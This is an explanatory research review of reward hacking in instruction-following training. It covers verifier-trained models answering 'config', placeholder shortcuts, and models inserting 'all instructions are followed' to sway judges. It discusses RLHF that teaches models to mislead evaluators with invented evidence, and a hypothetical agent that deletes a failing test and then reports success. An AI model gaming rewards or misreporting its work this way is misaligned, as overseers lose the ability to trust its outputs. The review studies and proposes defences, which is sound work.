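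However, the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares whole answers, fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. One prompt was a problem about pricing flowers, with constraints that included a minimum of 972 words and several keywords. The model ignored the problem and repeated the keywords in bold.

### Answers that meet the constraint and little else

DeepSeek V4 Pro's five-number reply would earn the full reward, although it barely addressed the request. Yoon and colleagues tested whether training with verifier rewards leads models to write such replies. They trained Tulu 3 and two small Qwen3 models on 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each, training each Qwen3 model both with and without thinking. GPT-5.6 Sol then rated the quality of the models' IFBench answers.

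Averaged over these five settings, the share of prompts on which the model met the constraints rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, but quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96, with a drop in every setting. One user asked the model to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. The model gave a reasonable explanation that already met the constraint before training, but replied "config" after training.

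The previous section's formula for the best policy under a penalty explains part of this. With one constraint, every passing answer earns the same reward, so training should make all of them more likely by the same factor. Suppose 2% of the starting policy's answers are full and pass, 3% are empty and pass, and the rest fail. If training eliminates the failures, 40% of answers will be full and 60% will be empty. Both kinds become 20 times as common, and empty answers end up in the majority because they were already the more common way to pass.

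*VerIF* (2025) provides some support for the idea that training makes rare successes common. Two models had a pass rate on IFEval more than 20% higher with 64 attempts per prompt than with one.

Filtering out failures can't explain the whole drop in quality. Yoon and colleagues found that quality fell by 2.05 points where an answer went from failing to passing, but also by 1.26 points where the answers before and after training both passed. Filtering alone should have left the mix of passing answers on those prompts unchanged. A likely reason is that a model learns general habits, such as writing less, which avoids many violations. Word-level constraints, such as limits on repetition, fit this explanation, with the largest gains in constraint satisfaction, the largest losses in quality and much shorter answers.

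Released models changed in the same direction. OLMo 3 is a family of open models whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In all three matched pairs, the later version met more constraints but wrote lower-quality answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) attributes the models' largest gains in precise instruction following to this stage. It also reports that training on a mixture of tasks prevented the overfitting that occurred with IFEval data alone. Quality still fell with the mixture, but because it included other tasks, the pairs don't establish that the constraint reward caused the fall.

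### How much of the loss is the judge's taste?

The prompt used to score quality lists depth and creativity among its criteria and describes depth as covering the topic with "sufficient detail." A judge using that prompt could prefer the long Catalonia paragraph for the same reason as the judges in LLMBar. Training made answers much shorter (from 485 tokens to 152 for the smaller Qwen3 model without thinking), so part of the measured loss in quality may be a penalty for brevity.

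The judge also rates how well each reply answers the request, ignoring the constraints. If a user asks for an emoji after every sentence, the judge may give a compliant answer a lower score because the emojis look silly in an explanation. This can't explain the 1.26-point drop, because the answers in both groups compared met the constraint, but brevity could still explain some of it.

ComplexBench, one of three other benchmarks in the study, uses narrower questions about each answer. Its utility questions cover whether the answer is useful and factually correct, so a general preference for detail has less influence on the results. After verifier-only training, accuracy on these questions fell in all five settings, by an average of 6.3 percentage points.

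*LIFT* (2026) provides evidence that doesn't depend on a judge. It describes training Qwen2.5-7B with a program that gives full reward when an answer meets every constraint and 1/256 otherwise. The constraints came from Pyatkin and colleagues' released training set. The median answer to new prompts fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and 18 after 390. By then, 38% of answers had fewer than 30 words and a score of at least 0.8. With *LIFT*'s own training set, the median stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no answers were both that short and that high-scoring.

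Answering "config" when asked to explain a function is a real failure, even though some requests need only a few words. The size of the average loss remains uncertain. A tester could narrow it down by shortening the starting model's answers without removing anything important and having the same judge rate both versions. Any difference in ratings would measure the judge's preference for length.

### CALIF: checking whether the answer fits the request

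Yoon and colleagues' remedy, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), starts from Bayes' rule. If $x$ is the request and $c$ the constraints, the probability of a good answer $y$ is proportional to the product of two terms:

$$p(y\mid x,c) \propto p(c\mid x,y)\times p(y\mid x)$$

The best answer maximizes the product of two terms, since the missing factor is the same for every answer. The first term is high when the answer meets the constraints, which a verifier checks. The second is high when the answer is a likely response to the request, but the verifier reward does not include it. "Config" meets the constraints but is an unlikely response to the request.

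To estimate the second term, Yoon and colleagues hide the constraints and use a frozen copy of the starting policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to calculate the average log probability of the answer's tokens:

$$\ell(y;x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

An average of −1.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 22% per token, and an average of −5.9 to less than 0.3%.

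Using this average directly as the reward led to repetition. Once a phrase has appeared several times, a language model can easily predict the next copy, so each repeat raises the average. The smaller Qwen3 model's answers grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 71% to 18%. Its quality score ended up lower than with the verifier alone.

CALIF therefore sets limits. Before training, the starting policy writes one answer to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone. The average log probability of the first, again with the constraints hidden, is the lower bound $\ell_0$. That of the second is the upper bound $\ell_1$. When $\ell_0 \le \ell_1$, an answer with average $\ell$ earns

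$$r = \begin{cases} r_{\text{ver}} & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0\\ r_{\text{ver}} + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[r_{\text{ver}}>0] & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1\\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1\end{cases}$$

In the main experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.1. Suppose the bounds are −1.6 and −0.7, and three answers meet the only constraint. An empty reply at −5 gets a reward of 1, a normal explanation at −1.2 gets 1.1, and a repetitive one at −0.4 gets 0.

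A bonus of 0.1 can have a large effect because the training algorithm normalizes rewards within each group of answers. If all eight answers in a group pass and half get the bonus, the training signal is +1 for those with the bonus and −1 for the rest. If four fail, two pass without the bonus, and two pass with it, the signals are about −1.0, +0.9 and +1.1, respectively. The model therefore mainly learns to pass at first, and learns to prefer the better kind of passing answer once most answers pass.

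The table gives results for the smaller Qwen3 model without thinking.

| Reward | Constraints met | Quality | Average log probability | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Verifier and direct likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower bound | 43.0% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
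| CALIF without the upper bound | 30.7% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Without the lower bound, very unlikely answers also get the bonus, and the model writes even less than with the verifier alone. Without the upper bound, answers get longer and more predictable. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting policy could not replace the bounds, because when it was strong enough to restore quality to 3.98, the model met constraints on only 23.0% of prompts.

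Across the five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction to 34.64% and left quality at 4.59, slightly above the starting average of 4.51. Its gain in constraint satisfaction was less than half that of verifier-only training, although some of the latter's gain came from replies such as "config" that no user would want. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-5.6 Sol, CALIF's answers had a 78.1% win rate against those from verifier-only training, with ties counted as half a win. On the three rubric-based benchmarks, CALIF improved on the starting policy in 40 of 45 comparisons, while verifier-only training did so in 14.

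Likelihood is still an imperfect stand-in for quality. If every word must start with the next letter of the alphabet, even a good answer would be an unlikely response to the request alone, so it might get no bonus either. This could help explain CALIF's smaller gains in constraint satisfaction.

Yoon and colleagues also tried giving the bonus to passing answers that a judge scored above its average. The table compares CALIF with the version that used a 30-billion-parameter judge.

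| Policy | Bonus | Constraints met | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | CALIF | 29.8% | 5.23 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Judge | 26.9% | 5.43 |
| Qwen3-4B with thinking | CALIF | 43.3% | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-4B with thinking | Judge | 41.0% | 5.32 |

The judge's bonus gave slightly higher quality, but the judge used the same prompt that later measured quality, which favored the bonus. CALIF did better on most of the other measures and uses less compute, since it needs at most one extra calculation with the frozen model per answer.

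### Adding a preference model or an intent check

Pyatkin and colleagues had earlier combined the verifier with a reward model trained on preferences. If $V$ is the verifier reward and $S$ the reward model's score, the combined reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>7\\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le 7\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0\end{cases}$$

They chose 7 because it was close to the reward model's average score.

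| Tulu 3 8B model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Verifier only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Verifier and preference model | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The combination recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2 but kept less than a quarter of the gain on IFBench. The formula may be one reason. If each constraint is worth one point, a plain answer that meets two constraints but scores below 7 earns 1.5, while a polished answer that meets only one of them and scores above 7 earns 2. Polish can then outweigh a violation, as it can with a reward model that discounts violations. CALIF avoids this by setting $\alpha = 0.1$, because with up to five constraints, each one is worth at least 0.2.

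A stricter approach requires an answer to satisfy both the constraints and the purpose of the request. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an instruction to write a blog title inside double angle brackets. A model can pass a program that looks for the brackets by returning the placeholder word "title" inside them. The researchers therefore had a language model check separately whether each answer fulfilled the purpose of the request. An answer received a reward of 1 if it passed this intent check and every constraint check, and 0 otherwise.

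Shortcuts were measured on a separate set of prompts kept out of training. A program looked for four patterns in the answers: copied placeholders, dummy list items, meaningless repetition and copied section markers. With the intent check, the rate of shortcuts fell from 14.53% to 7.60%. In a run with only program checks, the rate peaked at 65.74%, and a penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't solve the problem.

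With this method, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved from 72.6% to 83.7% on IFEval, and its average on 12 general tests stayed about the same. Without the intent check, the model scored 90.0% on IFEval but had a high rate of shortcuts. The program detects only known patterns, so it could miss a one-word reply like "config." Judges would have to recognize new shortcuts as they appeared.

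### Rubrics and checklists as rewards

For instructions about tone or audience, which programs can't check, a developer can write a rubric and have a judge check each item. In He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, the method has three steps:

1. A language model, trained on rubrics from human experts, writes a rubric for each training prompt.
2. A judge, trained on human verdicts, decides whether the answer meets each item.
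3. The answer earns 1 if it meets every item and 0 otherwise.

Training raised the judge's F1 score against human verdicts from 0.515, with prompting alone, to 0.728, about the same as o3-mini's 0.723. The researchers then used the judge to train Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta. The share of the model's answers that met the whole rubric on their benchmark, AdvancedIF, rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, and its score on MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations, rose from 37.4% to 40.3%. Its IFEval score barely changed, from 89.9% to 90.0%. Because o3-mini graded the first two tests, those gains depend partly on how accurately it grades.

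Giving credit for the share of items met produced a lower average on AdvancedIF, 53.6%, than the stricter reward. But it produced a higher score on conversations that carry instructions across several turns, 64.4% compared with 56.4%.

In early experiments, the policy learned to influence the judge by adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. Such claims may sway a language model, though not a program that counts words. The researchers responded by adding two items to every rubric, one against odd additions such as long self-evaluations and one against answers that stop mid-sentence. In one example without these items, the model wrote five number jokes for a kindergarten class, explained after each how it met the requirements, then revised and repeated the whole set. With the items, it wrote just the five jokes.

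Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, used checklists to label preference pairs instead. They generated a checklist for each of 130,000 real user instructions by having a model look at answers of varying quality and list the ways an answer could fail. Each item $k$ also got an importance weight $w_k$ from 0 to 100. A judge scored every item 25 times on the same scale, and the researchers averaged the scores. Where a program could check an item exactly, they averaged its verdict (0 or 100) with the judge's score. With $s_k$ as the result for item $k$, the answer's total is

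$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

DPO training used only the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on any single item. Averaging the item scores lets a good result on one item make up for a poor result on another, unlike an all-or-nothing reward.

In early runs, the model sometimes exploited this method too, by writing an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The researchers therefore added to every checklist a fully weighted item requiring a direct response without excess information. Grading was also slow, taking 92 hours on a machine with eight high-end GPUs. Using five scores per item cut this to 40 hours, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

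The table compares ways of labeling the pairs, all starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. FollowBench and InFoBench use language models to check constraints, and Arena-Hard compares whole answers.

| Labels from | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 |
| Judge with checklists | 78.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 |
| Same judge without checklists | 75.2 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 |
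| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 |

The second and third rows use the same 72-billion-parameter judge, so the checklists and the programs attached to them account for most of the difference. The IFEval gain is small, and Viswanathan and colleagues warn that slight differences on that test are probably noise.

The 27-billion-parameter version of the Skywork reward model from 2024 scored 89.9% on RewardBench's Chat Hard category, compared with 80.7% for checklist scores. Training a model on its choices still lowered that model's FollowBench score. On IFEval, the share of prompts on which the trained model met every constraint fell from 72.5% to 68.0% under the strict check but rose from 75.0% to 75.8% under the loose one. The loose check ignores asterisks and an answer's first or last line, so much of the drop under the strict check seems to have come from formatting or framing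 sentences added to answers that would otherwise have passed.

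## What does this mean for overseeing models stronger than their judges?

Developers who train a model on a judge's verdicts rely on the judge to detect if the model stops doing what users ask. If the judge prefers impressive answers even when they ignore part of the instruction, a more capable model can write more of these answers and make them more convincing, so the judge's approval becomes weaker evidence that the model followed the instruction. This is most worrying when the model is more capable than its judge, as when a developer grades a new model with an older one or people grade work they couldn't do themselves.

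### What a judge's approval is worth

Let $q$ be the share of a model's answers that follow the instruction. The judge approves a share $t$ of those answers and a share $f$ of the answers that break the instruction. Among the approved answers, the share that follow the instruction is

$$P(\text{follows}\mid\text{approved}) = \frac{q\,t}{q\,t + (1-q)\,f}$$

The table shows three invented models. In each case, the judge approves 90% of the answers that follow the instruction.

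| Model | Answers that follow | Violations approved | All answers approved | Approved answers that follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 70% | 20% | 69% | 91% |
| Stronger and better at following | 90% | 60% | 87% | 93% |
| Stronger but no better at following | 70% | 60% | 81% | 78% |

If the stronger model also follows instructions better, its approved answers are slightly more reliable than the weaker model's, but filtering by the judge's approval helps much less. Keeping only approved answers raises the share that follow the instruction from 70% to 91% for the weaker model, and from 90% to 93% for the stronger one. If $f$ rose to 90%, approval would carry no information.

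The last row is the dangerous case. Approvals rise from 69% to 81% even though the model breaks as many instructions as before. A developer who sees only the verdicts can't tell this model from one that has improved.

The argument from LLMBar-style pairs to this danger has several steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Some judges prefer polished answers that break the instruction | Direct tests, with the worst results from 2023 models |
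| Stronger models' violations are harder to detect | Direct tests for wrong answers, ambiguous results for broken instructions |
| Training on flawed verdicts makes a model's failures more convincing | Tests with human evaluators, for wrong answers |
| The same happens in long tasks | Mostly extrapolation |

LLMBar's NEIGHBOR pairs already set a stronger model's answer that ignores the instruction against a weaker model's answer that follows it. GPT-4 chose correctly only 85.4% of the time, even with the best prompt that Zeng and colleagues tried. However, GPT-4 was stronger than the models that wrote the answers, so the pairs don't test a judge that is weaker than the writer. The stronger writer also wasn't trying to win approval, since it was answering a different instruction.

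### Reasons to expect the problem to shrink

Judges improve too, and the best ones now get nearly 90% of LLMBar's adversarial pairs right. If developers upgrade their judges as often as their models, the gap between them may never grow large. The LLMBar scores only weakly support this, because the answers date from 2023 or earlier. A 2026 judge is far stronger than the models that wrote those answers, whereas the worry is about judges that are weaker than the models they grade.

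A better argument is that checking a constraint can be easier than meeting it. It's hard to write a good story without the letter e, but anyone can search a story for that letter. A word counter will catch every answer that exceeds the word limit, however well the model writes.

Language models can also check some constraints well. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark for following constraints over several turns of conversation, tested four open judges on 500 constraints, each paired with a task. For each pair, proprietary models wrote one answer meant to satisfy the constraint and one meant to violate it, and the judges decided whether each answer met the constraint. All four were better at detecting violations than at confirming that an answer complied.

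That seems to contradict IF-RewardBench, where judges had much lower F1 scores for violations than for met constraints. Part of the difference arises because only about a quarter of the constraints in IF-RewardBench are broken, and F1 tends to be lower for the rarer class. A judge that correctly classified 85% of met constraints and 85% of broken ones would have an F1 score of about 0.90 for met constraints and 0.74 for broken ones. This can't account for the scores of the weakest judges, which miss most violations.

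A model told to break a constraint will probably do so plainly, whereas the models in IF-RewardBench were trying to comply and often came close. *SEQUOR*'s results therefore suggest that judges can easily catch open violations, even when the writer may be stronger. They don't show whether a judge would catch a slight violation, or one in an answer written to win its approval.

### Why stronger models' responses are harder to judge

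Judges did worse on IF-RewardBench when stronger models had written the responses. Wen and colleagues think this is probably because those responses are better and vary less. The lower scores are the most direct evidence that adherence to instructions gets harder to judge as models improve, but they aren't evidence that responses persuade judges, since few of the pairs contain a lure.

Less variation between responses would make them harder to compare, even if each violation stayed just as visible. Suppose a judge notices each violation 60% of the time and never reports a false one. If the worse response in a pair breaks three constraints that the better one meets, the judge will notice at least one of those violations in 94% of cases. If it breaks only one, the judge will notice it in 60% of cases. Persuasion would instead lower the judge's 60% chance of noticing each violation.

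The way the benchmark selects instructions may add to the effect. Wen and colleagues prepared 2,459 instructions but kept only 842, because each one needed at least one clear ranking among its responses. The final set has 20 instructions answered by GPT-5 and 89 answered by MiniCPM4.1-8B, a small open model. GPT-5 probably gave eight equally good responses to many easy instructions, so the 20 that remain may be unusually hard.

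Judges' accuracy also fell as the number of constraints rose, and in conversations of four or more turns. If a judge is right about each constraint 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will be right about all five of five constraints 77% of the time, and all twenty of twenty 36% of the time. People are likely to give more capable models longer and more detailed instructions, so judging may get harder even if models don't become more persuasive. Constraints on style and situation also remain hard to judge.

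A tester could adapt *SEQUOR*'s method to separate persuasion from the other causes. Models of different strengths would each write an answer that breaks the same constraint by the same amount, such as by running ten words over a limit. The tester would measure how often the same judge marks the constraint as met. If the judge did so more often for stronger models, lower variance and harder instructions couldn't explain it.

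### Wrong answers from stronger models

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a very similar test for correctness in *Variation in Verification*. They had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's solutions one at a time without seeing the correct answers. As the solvers became stronger, judges accepted substantially more of their wrong solutions ($f$ in the formula above) but only slightly more of their correct ones ($t$).

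Lower variance can't explain this result, because the judges weren't comparing solutions. Harder problems probably don't explain it either, since the rate at which judges rejected wrong solutions didn't vary consistently with difficulty. One likely reason is that a strong model's wrong solutions contain fewer obvious mistakes, which makes them harder to reject even though nobody had trained the models to convince these judges.

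The effect changes how much a developer gains by discarding solutions the judge rejects. With GPT-4o as the judge, filtering removed about three quarters of the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B, presumably because the judge caught more of the smaller model's mistakes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues also found that a stronger judge does not always help more. In some cases, including some with strong solvers, GPT-4o helped no more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, and neither helped much.

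These results may not carry over to judging whether an answer follows instructions. To reject a wrong proof, a judge may have to find a flaw that it would have missed in its own work, but it can detect a missing section without any mathematical skill. The results are more relevant to constraints such as "include only accurate claims," which a judge can check only with knowledge of the subject.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines a possible remedy, in which stronger models debate and a weaker model judges. The method aims for truthful conclusions, so the paper is also only indirect evidence about whether answers follow instructions. Debate could help if an opponent pointed out a broken constraint that the judge had missed. The unhelpful debates on LLMBar used a different setup, in which copies of the judge discussed the answers among themselves.

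### People and persuasive mistakes

Human evaluators can make the same kind of mistake. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, 71 crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the 13-billion-parameter model's score on factual questions fell from 20 to 15 after this training, while ChatGPT scored 31.

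The models had learned ChatGPT's style. Before training, the model used a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. After training, it used one in 81% of them. The share of its answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When GPT-4 compared the answers, its ratings showed the same trends as the crowd workers' ratings, so using a model as the judge didn't solve the problem.

However, Gudibande and colleagues found that the imitation models followed instructions better than the models they started from, so the workers' high ratings partly reflected a real improvement. The workers also gave overall preferences, on different prompts from those in the factual test. The study shows that a model can earn high ratings despite limited factual knowledge, but it doesn't measure how often people approve an answer that breaks their instructions.

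Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes wrong answers more convincing. They used two tasks:

- **Reading questions.** A model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes, and access to the passage, to decide which answer was correct.
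- **Programming.** A model wrote a program to solve a problem. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on tests of their own.

The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the reading questions, one reward model learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments and another from Chatbot Arena preferences. For programming, the reward was whether the program passed the two simplest tests, which approximated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. The people in the main study judged the outputs without knowing whether they came from before or after training. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

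| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose even though the models barely became more accurate, much as it does for the third invented model. With the first reward, evaluators ended up doing worse than if they had guessed between the two answers. Even if they had approved every correct answer, they would have been at most 2.4 times as likely to approve a correct answer as a wrong one before training, and at most 1.5 times as likely afterward.

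After training, models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones could pass every test an evaluator wrote. Evaluators still used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become less careful.

Greater size or knowledge can't explain the change, because the comparison is between the same model before and after training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues also trained models on the true answers, and those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem.

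The time limit stands in for a gap in ability, since people without a time limit had supplied the correct answers to the reading questions. The study doesn't show how experts with more time, or with a list of points to check, would have done. It also measures correctness rather than adherence to instructions. The programming task comes closest to testing adherence, because an incorrect program doesn't do what the problem statement asks, but evaluators had to find hidden faults, whereas a broken word limit is easy to see.

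### From answers to actions

In a chat, the text that the judge reads usually contains the whole violation. In a longer task, a model may run programs, edit files and send messages before it writes a final report. Suppose a user asks it to fix a program without changing the tests. The model deletes the failing test and reports, clearly and politely, that all the tests now pass. The report is accurate but omits the deletion, so a judge that reads only the report can't find the violation, however capable it is.

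Many judges would lack information they need to check an answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* notes that standard judge prompts have no place for the system prompt, the policy the model had to follow or the tools it used, and that tests of agents mostly score the outcome instead of the steps. In one of its examples, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a model replies that the supplied passages don't give enough information. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three attempts. When the same judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range. On a set of such answers, the most capable judge had an F1 score of 0.217 for finding errors without the source, while a mid-range judge with the source had 0.336.

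Acting on an uninformed judge's verdicts can make a model less compliant with instructions. In an experiment with IFEval, a model revised its answers in response to a judge's criticism, and a program checked the results. The model's first answers met 84% of the constraints. Feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the task lowered this to 70%, and it fell further with each round. Simply telling the model to revise raised it to 87%, and giving the model an accurate list of its violations raised it to 90%. Feedback from a judge that saw the user's request but not the constraints lowered compliance nearly as much as feedback from one that saw neither.

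This experiment used short texts, but its last condition resembles a common arrangement in longer tasks, where a developer puts the rules in a system prompt and the judge sees only the user's request. Polish played no part in the model's losses. A developer has to make sure the judge can see the rules and the actions before asking whether an impressive report would mislead it.

Longer work can be hard to grade even when nothing is hidden. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, entered three models in the qualifying exam for the Polish body that rules on public procurement disputes. The models did well enough on the multiple-choice test, but none passed the part that required writing a legal judgment. A language model grading the written work often disagreed with the official examiners. This is a warning about one demanding task, with too few candidates to estimate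 how often judges fail.

A judge given the full record of a long task may also raise too many false alarms. Suppose it checks each of 200 actions separately and wrongly reports a violation 1% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm on 87% of the tasks in which the model did nothing wrong. A developer who ignored isolated alarms would also ignore a correct alarm about the single deleted test. A program can check some rules more reliably, for example by comparing the test files before and after the task, and its result won't depend on how well the model writes its report. No such program can check a rule like "make only changes the user would want", so the developer still needs a judge that can understand what the model did.
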